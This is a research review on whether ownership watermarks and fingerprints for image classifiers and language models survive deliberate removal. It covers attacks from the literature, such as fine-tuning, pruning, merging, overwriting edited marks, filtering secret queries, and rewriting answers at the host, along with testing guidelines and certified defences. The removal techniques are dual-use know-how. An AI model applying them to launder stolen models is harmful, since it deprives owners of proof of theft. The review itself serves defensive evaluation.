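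An owner could use this to recover evidence from a fine-tuned model, but only with permission to train it, perhaps from a court or through a service that lets customers fine-tune the model. The owner would also have to retrain unmarked models the same way for comparison, because retraining alone might raise watermark accuracy, especially when all the secret inputs share one planned answer.

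## Do language-model watermarks and fingerprints show the same gap?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers publish many of these models as files that anyone can download under a licence, so people can copy them without hacking. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) mentions Llama3-V, a 2024 model derived from another team's model without proper credit. Its makers withdrew it after outsiders traced its origin from its answers.

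Nasery and colleagues found that researchers had mostly tested ownership marks for language models against fine-tuning, merging and changes of prompt. Nasery's team then attacked ten schemes and bypassed most of them while keeping the models useful.

### How owners mark a language model

Watermarks on generated text have a different purpose, which is to let a detector recognise the text later. They work by biasing the choice of tokens. The code that does this is usually in the program that runs the model, and anyone who has the weights can delete it, as Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *EditMark*. So an ownership mark for a downloadable model has to be in the weights themselves.

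Most planted marks are trigger-set watermarks made of questions and answers, although papers on language models usually call them fingerprints. In Chain&Hash, the owner fine-tunes the model to answer unusual but natural questions with randomly chosen words. In Instructional Fingerprinting, the secret query is a request to decrypt a message.

Other schemes use model editing, which changes a few weights directly to give the model a new fact. EditMF, for example, plants the names of made-up novelists and their protagonists. EditMark, by Li and colleagues, uses questions with many correct answers and encodes the message in which of those answers the model gives.

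Suppose the question asks for two whole numbers between 0 and 5. There are 12 ordered answers: "1, 2", "1, 3", "1, 4", "2, 1", "2, 3", "2, 4" and so on. Counting from zero, "2, 4" is number 5, or 101 in binary, so a model that always gives this answer carries those three bits. The real questions ask for five numbers out of 89, which allows

89 × 88 × 87 × 86 × 85 ≈ 4.98 billion

ordered answers. This is slightly more than 2³², so each question carries 32 bits. Editing them into one layer takes less than 20 seconds.

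### Six attacks on EditMark

Li and colleagues put 128-bit marks, or four questions each, into five models with between 1.5 and 8 billion weights. They fine-tuned the marked models with LoRA, the usual way to fine-tune large models with less compute. LoRA freezes the existing weights and trains two thin matrices, whose product it adds to a layer's weights. For a layer of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, a typical setting trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. This restricts the kind of change that fine-tuning can make, as does a low learning rate.

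| Attack | Setting | Questions still answered as planned |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA fine-tuning | 2,000 web texts, three epochs | Over 90% in four models, noticeably fewer in Qwen-7B |
| Quantisation | 8 bits per weight | 100% |
| Editing other facts | 10 to 50 facts, same layer | 95% to 100% |
| Overwriting, question format unknown | New mark, same layer | 4% to 74% |
| Overwriting, question format known | New mark, same layer | 3% to 40% |

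Storing the weights in 4 bits removed part of the mark but badly damaged the models. Random noise and magnitude pruning also weakened the mark, with some loss of performance. Pruning reduced Baichuan-7B's score on a grammar test by 27.3%, but LLaMA-3-8B lost only 5.0% on a general-knowledge exam, and Qwen-7B lost 4.8% on a language-understanding test. Li and colleagues count these losses as a defence, although the last two would fit within the five-point limit from the image-classifier studies.

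Overwriting is an adaptive attack, because the attacker uses EditMark itself to write a new message into the same layer. Writing the first mark changed average benchmark scores by half a point or less, so writing a second would presumably change them about as little. Li and colleagues acknowledge that strong attacks can remove their mark.

Even a low percentage is sometimes enough to detect a stolen copy. An unmarked model would almost never give the planned five numbers in the planned order, so one correct answer is strong evidence of copying. GPT2-XL, at 40%, still gave an average of 1.6 of the four planned answers. The owner could often recognise such a copy, but couldn't read the full message identifying the customer who leaked it. In Baichuan-7B, at 3% to 4%, at least five copies in six would give none of the planned answers.

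### Memorised texts and merged models

EverTracer, by Xu, Han and Xing (2025), checks whether a model has memorised 100 ordinary news texts. The owner fine-tunes the model on these texts before releasing it. A model that has memorised a text gives its exact wording a higher probability than slightly altered versions. EverTracer measures this difference using ten altered versions of each text. It then subtracts the difference measured on a reference model trained on similar texts, so that common phrases don't look memorised.

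The cut-off is set so that 5% of unseen texts count as memorised. An unmarked model therefore scores about 5%, while freshly marked models scored at least 97%. To run the test, the owner needs the suspect model's token probabilities, which a dishonest host could withhold or falsify.

The pruning tests used LLM-Pruner, which deletes whole groups of connected weights. This does much more damage than deleting the same share of scattered small weights, so the pruning rates are far below the 80% or 90% common for image classifiers. The table shows how much of each mark remained in LLaMA-2-7B. With ProFLingo, the model's owner searches for odd strings of text that make the original model give particular wrong answers, without planting anything in the model.

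| What the attacker deletes | EverTracer | Chain&Hash | ProFLingo | Instructional Fingerprinting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 20% | 27% | 30% | 24% | 0% |
| Smallest 5%, by absolute values | 13% | 30% | 4% | 0% |
| Smallest 5%, by squared values | 16% | 40% | 12% | 0% |
| 20% with the least estimated effect on the loss | 72% | 70% | 2% | 0% |

These percentages aren't directly comparable. If the results for the 100 texts are independent, an unmarked model would reach EverTracer's lowest score, 13%, about once in 700 tries. Chain&Hash used only ten questions, but an unmarked model would be very unlikely to give even three of the ten random words.

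Fine-tuning reversed the ranking. Xu and colleagues trained four marked models with LoRA on 6,000 to 52,000 instructions for one or two epochs. Chain&Hash dropped to 0% in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, and *KinGuard* (2026) also reports that fine-tuning erased it completely. EverTracer's result depended on which texts the owner had used. With one news collection, it scored 82% to 98% in 11 of the 12 combinations and 15% in the other. With a second collection, its scores ranged from 18% to 90%.

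Xu and colleagues also tested merging, which combines the weights of two models to get the skills of both. It works best when the models descend from the same original, as many published language models do. The simplest form sets each new weight to αa + (1 − α)b, where a is the marked model's weight and b is the other model's. If marking raised a weight from 0.50 to 0.60 and the other model still has 0.50, merging at α = 0.1 gives 0.51. This removes most of the change that carries the mark, while the second model keeps the result useful. People routinely merge models with free tools, so a mark should survive it.

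Xu and colleagues used four methods to merge a marked Mistral-7B with Mistral's own instruction-following version. EverTracer could still identify the merged model when the marked model's share was only 0.1, while Chain&Hash had already weakened considerably at a share of 0.7. Merging is a substantial test beyond pruning and fine-tuning, but Xu and colleagues note that attacks designed to erase memorised texts remain unstudied.

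### Fingerprints in the statistics of the weights

*SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) identifies a model by statistics of its existing weights. This requires no embedded watermark, but the examiner needs the weights of both the original and the suspect model. The method is designed to withstand scrambling of W_Q and W_K and reordering of channels, which are both symmetries of transformers.

SELF multiplies the matrices as W_Q W_Kᵀ, which cancels the scrambling, and takes the 256 largest singular values. These measure how much a matrix stretches space in its main directions, and reordering doesn't change them. SELF also takes the 256 largest eigenvalues of W_Qᵀ W_K, and computes both sets for each of the first eight layers. The distance between two models is the sum of the absolute differences between these numbers, after rescaling. A distance below 24 counts as evidence of copying.

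Reordering and scrambling a small model put it at a distance of at most 0.026 from the original. CodeLlama-7B, which its developers made by training Llama-2-7B on another 500 billion tokens, was at a distance of 12.7 from Llama-2-7B. That training was far longer than any fine-tuning test in the image-classifier papers. The nearest unrelated model was at 34.5, and a heavily pruned descendant with 1.3 billion weights came closer to that distance, at 23.3.

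Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best accuracy, 99.6%, on a benchmark of 65 models, so that figure slightly overstates the accuracy to expect on other models. But any threshold from 22 to 26 would have kept accuracy on the benchmark above 99%. SELF easily recognised all three parents of one merged model, but it failed to detect the original model in another merge, where the original's share was very small.

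They also tested an attacker who knows the whole method and fine-tunes Llama-2-7B to change its fingerprint. After nine steps, the model was no longer useful, but its fingerprint distance from the original was still below 17. In a second version, the attacker tried to imitate Qwen2.5-7B. When the model became useless, its distance was about 6 from Llama and 53 from Qwen.

The first attack may be weaker than it looks because it minimises 1/d, where d is the distance. The gradient of 1/d shrinks with the square of d, so at a distance of 16 it is 1/256 as large as at a distance of 1. An attacker who maximised distance directly, in small steps, might get further.

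The tests also leave out rescaling. A normalisation layer before each attention layer multiplies every channel by a stored factor. Moving part of that factor into the attention weights should leave the model's answers unchanged but alter the products that SELF uses. An examiner could probably cancel this change by multiplying the factors into the weights before computing the fingerprint.

### A server that filters out the mark

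Huang, Shao and Baluta (2026), in *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training*, consider an attack during training. In federated learning, several organisations train a model together, but each keeps its data and sends only weight changes to a central server. To be able to prove later that a model contains its contribution, a participant can train on watermarked text, which carries a hidden preference for certain tokens. The model picks up this preference, which then serves as an ownership mark.

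The server can defeat this by discarding unusual contributions. The strongest filter tested removed every existing mark that had survived simple averaging. CAMOMARK, the scheme proposed in the same paper, adjusts the marked contributions to resemble ordinary ones, and its marks remained detectable in all six combinations of model and dataset.

They then attacked the finished models, which had between 410 million and 1 billion weights. The attacks were LoRA fine-tuning for up to 15 epochs on similar text or five on different text, pruning 20% or 40% of the weights and then fine-tuning, and distillation. A mark counted as detected if the result would arise by chance less than 5% of the time.

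When one participant's marked text made up 3.3% of the training data, the owner failed to detect the mark in 21 of the 54 tests. The evidence was already weak before the attacks, when the probability of a chance result was as high as 4.6%. When two participants pooled their evidence, for a share of 6.6%, all 54 tests succeeded, so testing only the larger share would have missed these failures.

Distillation hardly weakened the mark, probably because the new model started with the marked model's weights. But the extraction attacks on image classifiers usually started from random weights or an unrelated network. Few thieves could train a large language model from scratch, because it takes enormous amounts of text and computing power. A more realistic test would start from another published model and train it on the stolen model's answers.

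### A host that controls every question and answer

Nasery and colleagues study an attacker who has the model's weights and sells access to the model. The attacker knows how the scheme works but not the owner's secret questions. The attacker can inspect each question before the model answers it and alter the answer before returning it, and the owner sees only the returned text.

A host running an image classifier can also alter inputs, but a host running a language model has more freedom because most questions have many acceptable answers. It can avoid giving a planted answer without erasing it from the weights, so surviving pruning or fine-tuning does not protect against this.

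The attacks exploit four weaknesses:

- Owners often look for an exact answer, so the host can steer the model away from its most likely wording.
- Models are unusually certain of memorised answers. The host can intervene only when it sees this certainty and leave ordinary answers alone.
- Some secret questions are strings of nonsense, which a small language model can recognise and block.
- Some marks give many answers the same statistical pattern. The host can learn the pattern from the model's other answers and suppress it.

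Nasery and colleagues assume that the host can't run another model of the same quality. Otherwise the host could use that model to rewrite every answer or to replace the stolen one.

They tested Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with roughly 1 to 8 billion weights, mostly with 16 or 128 secret questions. An owner can check whether the response begins with the planted answer, or whether the answer or a keyword appears anywhere in the response. Where there was a choice, the table shows results under the more lenient checks. Usefulness is the model's average score on four benchmarks, relative to its score before the attack.

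| Scheme | What the mark consists of | Secret questions that failed | Loss of usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | Replies to "decrypt this" requests | 100% | Under 5% |
| Perinucleus | Unlikely but sensible answers | 100% | Under 5% |
| Implicit Fingerprints | Longer, natural-looking answers | 100% | Under 10% |
| Chain&Hash | Random words as answers | 95% | Under 6% |
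| FPEdit | Short edited associations | About 90% | About 10% |
| EditMF | Facts about made-up novels | About 95% on Qwen, 70% on Llama | Almost none |
| ProFLingo | Nonsense prefixes that cause wrong answers | 100% | Almost none |
| RoFL | Nonsense questions and answers | 100% | Almost none |
| MergePrint | Nonsense questions, built to survive merging | 100% | Almost none |
| Domain-specific watermark | Token preferences on one subject | 65% | 8% |

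The paper's summary gives 100% for eight of the ten schemes, including Chain&Hash and FPEdit, but these are the best results for the attacker. Its abstract overstates the results by saying that the attacks bypass all ten completely. The percentages count individual questions, and the owner needs only enough successes to rule out chance. For Chain&Hash, about six of the 128 questions (5%) still produce their random words. For EditMF on Llama, about five of 16 fictional facts survive. With the domain-specific watermark, about 35 of 100 answers still pass a test that an unmarked answer passes 1% of the time. An owner could probably still prove copying in all three cases.

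Six schemes failed completely even under lenient checks. MergePrint is a clear example of the gap. It was designed to survive merging, but a simple input filter blocked all its queries.

Making a mark survive fine-tuning can also make it easier for the model's host to hide. Nasery and colleagues point out that owners can't simply train the model to be less certain of the planted answers, because fine-tuning then erases them more easily. A designer who tests only against fine-tuning is therefore likely to choose the high certainty that reveals the mark. FPEdit's edited answers were less certain, and hiding them reduced the model's usefulness more.

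EditMark wasn't among the ten schemes. Its questions read like ordinary mathematics, so filtering them would be difficult. But if a host changed just one of the five numbers in an answer, the owner would read the wrong message from it. Li and colleagues assume the attacker can control how the model generates text, but they tested this only by varying the randomness of its answers. Four of the five models still gave every planned answer at the highest setting.

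### Schemes from 2026

Nasery and colleagues recommend natural questions, answers that don't stand out in the model's probabilities, and checks that don't depend on exact wording. They also recommend independent marks that an attacker can't discover by questioning the model.

Some later schemes still rely on exact wording. *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) uses secret questions that mix languages. Its threat model includes an attacker who can fine-tune, quantise or prune the model and filter suspicious questions. However, the owner checks whether the response begins with the planted answer, which is the strictest kind of check and the easiest for a host to defeat by changing the first few words. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that its marks mostly survive quantisation and fine-tuning on general and medical instructions.

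*Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) considers a more ambitious attacker, who runs several stolen models together, each with its own mark. The attacker tries to hide every mark while making the combined models perform at least as well as the best single one.

Several papers on fingerprints that rely on a model's internal activity now discuss adaptive attacks. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026), which uses the internal pattern behind a model's refusals, acknowledges that nobody has tested its fingerprint against an attack aimed at that pattern. *AttnDiff* (2026) tried such an attack on its own fingerprint, using 96 steps of LoRA training and an attacker who knew up to 80% of the 60 pairs of test inputs. On new inputs, similarity to the original stayed at 0.988 or higher, where 1 is a perfect match. But the attack barely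 worked even on the inputs it trained on, where similarity was still 0.917 when the attacker knew 80% of the pairs. The result on new inputs is therefore weak evidence of robustness, and the paper calls the experiment a pilot.

*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) used a stronger attack. The attacker knew the full method and trained the model to look different on a substitute set of test inputs. Similarity on those inputs fell towards −1, but most of the resemblance remained on the owner's private inputs. For one model, doubling the strength of the attack hid little more of the fingerprint and made the model much worse.

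PROSE, by Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), follows several of the recommendations for marks that an owner checks by asking questions. It trains the model to organise its conclusions in particular ways on one subject, such as how a medical answer connects the evidence to the diagnosis. The owner asks 100 ordinary questions on that subject and counts the answers with a planted structure. Sun and colleagues estimated from unmarked models that at most 2.95% of answers match by chance. For a one-in-a-thousand risk of a false accusation, the threshold is

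100 × 0.0295 + √(50 × ln 1000) ≈ 21.5,

which they round up to 22. Three models exceeded it in all 19 conditions, including pruning, fine-tuning, distillation and rewriting of the answers.

PROSE may still be vulnerable to a host that studies the model's answers. All the marked answers use the same small set of structures, and ordinary questions are enough to trigger them. A host could ask many medical questions, compare the conclusions with those of another model and rewrite the structures that appear too often. Sun and colleagues assume that the host doesn't have the owner's list of structures, but the host may be able to work out enough of it from the answers.

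## What must a test contain to support a claim of robustness?

A claim of robustness has to specify the attacker and the attacker's limits. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) make this point about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model answer wrongly. They call the description of the attacker a threat model and divide it into goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without a threat model, they argue, a claim is either impossible to refute or trivially false.

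For a trigger-set watermark, an example of a claim with a threat model is that an attacker who has the weights, knows the scheme but not the key, and holds 10,000 labelled images can't bring watermark accuracy below 15% without losing more than five percentage points of ordinary accuracy. One attack that succeeds within these limits refutes the claim. A successful attack that uses 30,000 images doesn't refute it, but may show that the claim is too narrow to be useful.

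### What the attacker knows and has

Carlini and colleagues say testers should assume that the attacker knows the method, as cryptographers do. A defender may keep a key secret, but the key should be easy to replace if it leaks, and attackers shouldn't be able to extract it. Trigger-set watermarks have trouble with both conditions. Their key is the set of secret inputs, which an owner can't change in a copy that a thief already holds. Dehydra, an attack by Lu and colleagues, also reconstructs usable substitutes for those inputs from the model's weights.

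The usual limit on an attacker's capabilities is data. Lukas and colleagues also think that someone with plenty of labelled images has little reason to steal a model. The table shows roughly how much data different attacks on CIFAR-10 models have needed, out of a training set of 50,000 images.

| Attacker's data | Share of training set | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | Pruning, reordering and rescaling units, Dehydra against marks with one shared answer |
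| 300 labelled images | 0.6% | Laundering, against stamped images |
| 1,000 labelled images | 2% | Dehydra, against marks in general |
| 5,000 unlabelled images | 10% | Transfer learning on the stolen model's answers |
| 10,000 labelled images | 20% | REFIT |
| 20,000 unlabelled images | 40% | Retraining from scratch on the stolen model's answers |

A test should run attacks with several amounts of data, because a mark that survives every attack with 1,000 images may still fail against a thief who has 10,000. It should also report the accuracy the thief could reach by training a model on the same data without using the stolen one. In the REFIT experiments, a model trained this way on 10,000 images reached 87.4%, at least 3.8 points below the stolen models after the attack.

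The argument that anyone with enough data would develop their own model is sound for labelled data, but some papers also apply it to extraction, which needs only unlabelled images. *SEW*, a 2026 scheme, leaves extraction out of its tests for this reason. Lu and colleagues say extraction requires over 30% of the training data, which holds for retraining from scratch but not for transfer learning.

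Lu and colleagues also mention thieves who lack computing power or expertise. These thieves matter for large language models, because text is plentiful and training is expensive. A test that limits only the attacker's data could therefore leave out the people with the most reason to steal a model, who have enough text but cannot afford the training.

### Surviving ordinary use and resisting removal

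*WGLE* (2025), a watermark for networks that process graphs, defines robustness as continuing to work after post-processing "such as pruning or fine-tuning". Surviving these changes in normal use is useful, but a claim that the watermark resists deliberate removal needs different evidence.

To show that a mark survives normal use, a tester should survey the fine-tuning recipes, pruning tools and number formats that customers use, apply them at normal settings, and report how often the mark survives. If 98 of 100 copies modified this way still carry the mark, the owner has a good estimate of how often it will survive changes made by honest customers.

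The same survey provides little evidence of how a watermark would hold up against a thief. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but an attacker searches for it deliberately.

For watermarks, the gap between typical and worst-case changes to a model's weights can be large. *Towards Robust Model Watermark via Reducing Parametric Vulnerability* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2023) measured how far a marked model's weights had to move, relative to their overall size, before the mark was mostly gone. Fine-tuning on ordinary images moved them by 14%, but 3% was enough when the weights were moved in the direction that weakens the mark fastest.

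A thief can't compute that direction exactly because it depends on the secret inputs, although reconstructed inputs may give a close approximation. The owner can compute it and could measure this distance before releasing the model. A short distance wouldn't prove that a thief can find the direction, but it would indicate a possible weakness that pruning and gentle fine-tuning can't reveal.

### Guidelines for testing removal

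Lukas and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both ended their studies with advice for testers. Combined, it comes to this:

- Set the decision threshold with unmarked models, because nobody can otherwise tell whether a mark has survived. Some of these models should have unusual training. In frontier stitching, the planned answers are the true classes of slightly altered images, so a stranger who trains a model to resist altered images raises its watermark accuracy without copying anything. At the prices Lukas and colleagues quote, their 20 unmarked ImageNet models would cost about $860 to train.
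- Run all the known kinds of attack, since a thief needs only one that works.
- Tune the attacks. The inventors of the hidden-logo scheme had reported that thieves couldn't pick out its secret images, but Lee and colleagues built a detector that was right at least 85% of the time on four of five datasets.
- Design attacks for the particular scheme. Without weight shifting, Lukas and colleagues would have found no way to remove Uchida's mark by modifying the model.
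- Use several datasets, including a small one, one with large images and one with many classes. Weight shifting also removed Adi's mark on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet, while for frontier stitching it was the other way round.
- Report accuracy for each class. Lukas and colleagues found that some schemes can make a model forget a whole class while it learns the mark. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, this lowers average accuracy by only about 0.1 points.
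- Report how many images and true labels an attack used, and its running time as a share of training from scratch. A thief has little use for an attack that costs more than an honest model.
- Test rival ownership claims on models from which the attacker has already tried to remove the owner's mark. Otherwise, the owner can still prove the theft. When Lee and colleagues did this by extraction, the thief's planted inputs outscored the owner's by at least 60 points in 21 of 55 models.

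Tests should report accuracy per class for attacked models as well. An attack that ruins one class out of 100 lowers average accuracy by about one percentage point, well within the usual five-point limit, but the resulting model is useless to a thief who needs that class.

### A game between owner and thief

Lukas and colleagues treat the owner's and thief's choices of settings as a game. Each cell of a table holds the attacked model's accuracy if the attack succeeds, and zero if the watermark survives or the attack lowers accuracy by more than five points.

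In an invented example, the marked model starts at 94%. The owner decides how often to repeat the secret inputs during training, and the thief chooses the learning rate for fine-tuning.

| | Few repetitions | Many repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| Low learning rate | 93 | 0 |
| High learning rate | 92 | 90 |

The thief takes the best cell in the column the owner has chosen, which is 93 with few repetitions and 90 with many. The owner wants the thief to end up with the worse model, so the owner chooses many repetitions. The thief responds with the high rate and gets 90. This is a Nash equilibrium because neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. The thief breaks the scheme but loses four points.

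Now suppose the experimenter never tries the high learning rate, which leaves only the top row of the table. Few repetitions still give 93, but many give 0, so the owner chooses many. The same watermark then appears robust because the experiment left out the other row.

Every claim of robustness should also state its utility limit. If the thief could accept a loss of only three points, the 90 would become a zero and the scheme would look robust on the full table too. The game slightly favours the thief because it assumes that both sides can see the whole table, which a real thief could only estimate by practising on another marked model.

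### Adaptive attacks can also be weak

This advice closely matches what researchers had already learned from adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues warn that running existing attacks at their default settings is not enough, because their inventors tuned them against older defences. For example, some defences distort the gradients that standard attacks follow. Those attacks then fail, but the model may be just as easy to fool for an attacker who estimates the gradients by querying it. Similarly, a new watermark may survive fine-tuning at a learning rate borrowed from an old paper but be removed at a different one.

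*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends constructing the adaptive attack after the defence is complete. If the designers then change the defence, they need another attack adapted to the change. The paper compares this final attack to held-out test data. By the same logic, if designers adjust a watermark until it passes a fixed list of attacks, passing that list is no longer evidence of robustness.

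Even a sincere attempt at an adaptive attack can fall short. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen defences from leading conferences, although the defences' designers had tried to evaluate them with adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive testing cannot be automated. One adaptive experiment is more than most watermark papers include, but it may also fall short.

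### Have harder tests produced better watermarks?

Gan and colleagues tried to remove the weakness they had measured. Their method trains the model so that nearby weight settings keep the mark too. It minimises

L(θ, ordinary images) + α · max L(θ + δ, secret inputs),

where L is the model's loss, θ is its weights and δ is any change no larger than a fraction ε of their overall size. On CIFAR-10, ε was 2%. Finding the worst δ exactly is impractical, so at each step the method moves the weights by the full 2% in the direction that raises the loss on the secret inputs fastest. It works out how to repair the mark from there, and applies the repair to the original weights.

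The first version barely helped. With stamped images, watermark accuracy after fine-tuning was 58%, compared with 57% for ordinary marking. Gan and colleagues traced the problem to the normalisation layers. These had processed the secret inputs using averages from those inputs, but an attacker fine-tunes on ordinary images. When the researchers used averages from ordinary images for both kinds of input, accuracy rose to 97%.

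The tests covered six existing attacks on the watermarks, including fine-pruning and laundering, and the attacker had 20% of the training images. Fine-tuning used a schedule similar to REFIT's, starting at a learning rate of 0.05 and halving it every five epochs. The table shows watermark accuracy after fine-tuning and after the most damaging of the six attacks. The ImageNet task has 100 classes.

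| Secret inputs | Ordinary marking, fine-tuning | Ordinary marking, worst attack | New method, fine-tuning | New method, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stamped images, CIFAR-10 | 57% | 17% | 97% | 69% |
| Noise, CIFAR-10 | 28% | 1% | 67% | 3% |
| Unrelated images, CIFAR-10 | 19% | 3% | 96% | 87% |
| Stamped images, ImageNet | 22% | 4% | 58% | 21% |
| Noise, ImageNet | 10% | 3% | 34% | 1% |
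| Unrelated images, ImageNet | 47% | 24% | 94% | 82% |

This is progress, especially for unrelated images, and it withstood a fine-tuning attack strong enough to badly damage ordinary marks. The method lowered ordinary accuracy by less than half a percentage point on CIFAR-10 and by one to three points on ImageNet.

The noise marks still failed. On CIFAR-10, laundering left 3% of the mark, and a thief would choose that attack. Gan and colleagues summarise each mark by its average loss over the six attacks, which is 46 points for noise on CIFAR-10 and makes it seem that about half the mark remains. They answer that an owner can use unrelated images instead. Laundering is poorly suited to those images because they contain no stamp to recover, so their good result against it is less informative than the others.

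None of the six attacks was designed to defeat the new method. Gan and colleagues acknowledge that their training assumes the thief won't change the weights much, while a real thief only has to keep the model accurate. They call resistance to small changes a prerequisite for resistance to real attacks. An adaptive attacker would presumably try to change the weights more, perhaps with a penalty on their size, or start a new model from different weights.

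### A mark that ignores near misses

*SEW* is designed to counter attacks that reconstruct an approximate stamp. It trains the model to give the planned answer for images with the exact stamp and the true class for images with a noisy version of the stamp. The training procedure adjusts the amount of noise automatically.

Its tests used six attacks: four methods that reconstruct or unlearn backdoors (Dehydra, Neural Cleanse, MOTH and FeatureRE), plus fine-tuning and fine-pruning. The table shows results for three of them on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs. The marked model's ordinary accuracy was 92.8% before the attacks.

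| Attack | Watermark accuracy, same stamp without *SEW* | Watermark accuracy with *SEW* | Ordinary accuracy with *SEW* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dehydra | 3% | 99% | 92.2% |
| MOTH | 8% | 98% | 90.7% |
| FeatureRE | 8% | 98% | 91.7% |

The comparison isolates the effect of the extra training images well, because the stamp is the same in both columns. The paper's explanation is less well supported. The paper measures how much noise a secret input tolerates before the model stops giving the planned answer, and attributes robustness to low tolerance. But ISSBA, another mark in the same tests, had almost the same tolerance as *SEW* (0.037 against 0.036), and Dehydra cut ISSBA to 4%.

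Dehydra may also have been weaker here than in its inventors' tests. It left the exponential-weighting mark at 89% and lowered that model's ordinary accuracy by about one point. Lu and colleagues had reduced the same kind of mark to 7%, with a 4.7-point loss of accuracy. The networks differed, so the attack's settings may not explain the gap, but if an attack can't reproduce a known success, its failure against a new scheme is poor evidence of robustness. Testers could routinely check for this by running each attack on a mark it has already beaten.

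For fine-tuning, *SEW* used learning rates of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. The mark weakened only when the model's ordinary accuracy had fallen unacceptably. Testing these three rates is far better than testing a single low one, but it leaves out values around 0.05, where REFIT usually starts. If the rate stayed at 0.1 throughout, the model also had no chance to recover its accuracy.

The paper includes one adaptive test, in which an attacker who knows that the mark ignores noisy stamps adds noise to every incoming image. Noise at a level of 0.05 cut watermark accuracy from 100% to 15%, but the attack failed because it also cut ordinary accuracy from 93% to 63%. The obvious next test is to fine-tune the stolen model on noisy images as well, since Guo and colleagues greatly reduced the loss of accuracy with that kind of combination.

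The other gap is the lack of an extraction test. Extraction had already removed ordinary stamped marks, and a mark that responds only to one exact stamp seems even less likely to carry over to a copied model.

### Guarantees within a fixed distance

A certified watermark comes with a proof that no change to the weights below a certain size can remove it, a lower bound that experiments can't provide. In 2020, Goldberger and colleagues calculated the smallest change that removes a mark, but only for a network with 150 hidden units. *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* (Bansal, Chiang and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that works for modern image classifiers.

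The owner makes many copies of the suspect model, adds random noise to the weights of each, and measures watermark accuracy on every copy. The score that counts is the median. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the thief has moved the weights by a total distance of less than ε, the median can't be lower than a particular percentile of the scores for the original marked model:

median after the attack ≥ score at percentile Φ(−ε/σ) before it.

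Φ(x) is the share of the standard bell curve below x, so Φ(−1) is about 16%. Suppose σ and ε are both 1, and 84% of the noisy copies of the original model give at least 70 of 100 planned answers. Then, apart from a small allowance for sampling error, the median score among noisy copies of any model within distance 1 is also at least 70. To guarantee the same median at distance 2, about 98% of the original model's noisy copies would have to score at least 70.

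The proof relies on the noise added to the weights being Gaussian, with standard deviation σ. When a thief shifts the weights by a distance ε, the proportion of noisy copies that score badly can grow by only a limited amount. If it was Φ(−ε/σ) before the shift, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, it can't exceed one half afterwards, so the median score remains good. To make the noisy copies score well before any shift, the owner adds noise to the weights while training the model to give the secret answers.

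A certified guarantee covers every attack that keeps the model within the certified distance of the original, including attacks not yet invented. Bansal and colleagues describe their certified distance as substantial relative to the range of meaningful distances, which is limited because a large enough distance would also include models that never carried the watermark.

They concede that an attacker who can move the weights only a fixed distance isn't completely realistic, but argue that a mark should at least withstand small changes. They also treat distance as a rough measure of effort. If each training step moves the weights by at most the learning rate times the length of the gradient, covering a distance of 1 with gradients of length 1 takes at least 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001, but could take only 20 at 0.05. An attacker can therefore raise the learning rate to get beyond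 the guaranteed distance in far fewer steps.

Real attacks can move the weights much further than that. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, has about 11 million weights. If their typical size were 0.01, the weight vector's length would be 0.01 × √11,000,000 ≈ 33, and the 14% change that Gan and colleagues measured for fine-tuning would be a distance of about 4.6. A guarantee up to distance 1 would not cover such an attack.

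Checking the median also requires the suspect model's weights, since the owner has to add noise to them. Bansal and colleagues found that the same noisy training made marks more durable even when checked with ordinary queries, which the proof doesn't cover. But according to Gan and colleagues, they had fine-tuned at learning rates of only 0.001 or 0.0001. When Gan and colleagues fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 with a learning rate starting at 0.05, 27% of the stamped mark, 0.1% of the noise mark and 10% of the unrelated mark remained. All three figures are lower than for ordinary marking.

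Rescaling is another problem for the certified check. A thief could shrink the weights in front of a normalisation layer to a hundredth of their size and adjust the stored averages to match, which leaves the model's answers unchanged. The owner's noise would then be a hundred times larger relative to those weights, and the noisy copies would probably give useless answers. The proof still holds, because it doesn't cover such a large change to the weights. The owner could still query the model without noise, or undo the scaling using the original, but would first have to notice the rescaling.

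*Cert-LAS* (2026) applies the idea to text-to-image models, with different amounts of noise in different layers. The model failed to learn the mark when every layer had the same amount of noise. Under attacks that could move the weights a distance of up to 0.8 in the most damaging direction, the detection rate stayed above 96.5% at a false-alarm rate of one in a million, while every other scheme compared failed. *Cert-LAS* also removed a tenfold gap between the effects of random and deliberately chosen changes, a gap that tests based on ordinary processing tend to miss.

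No certificate of this kind covers extraction from scratch, because the new network can end up at any distance from the original. Bansal and colleagues say that their watermark doesn't resist such extraction.
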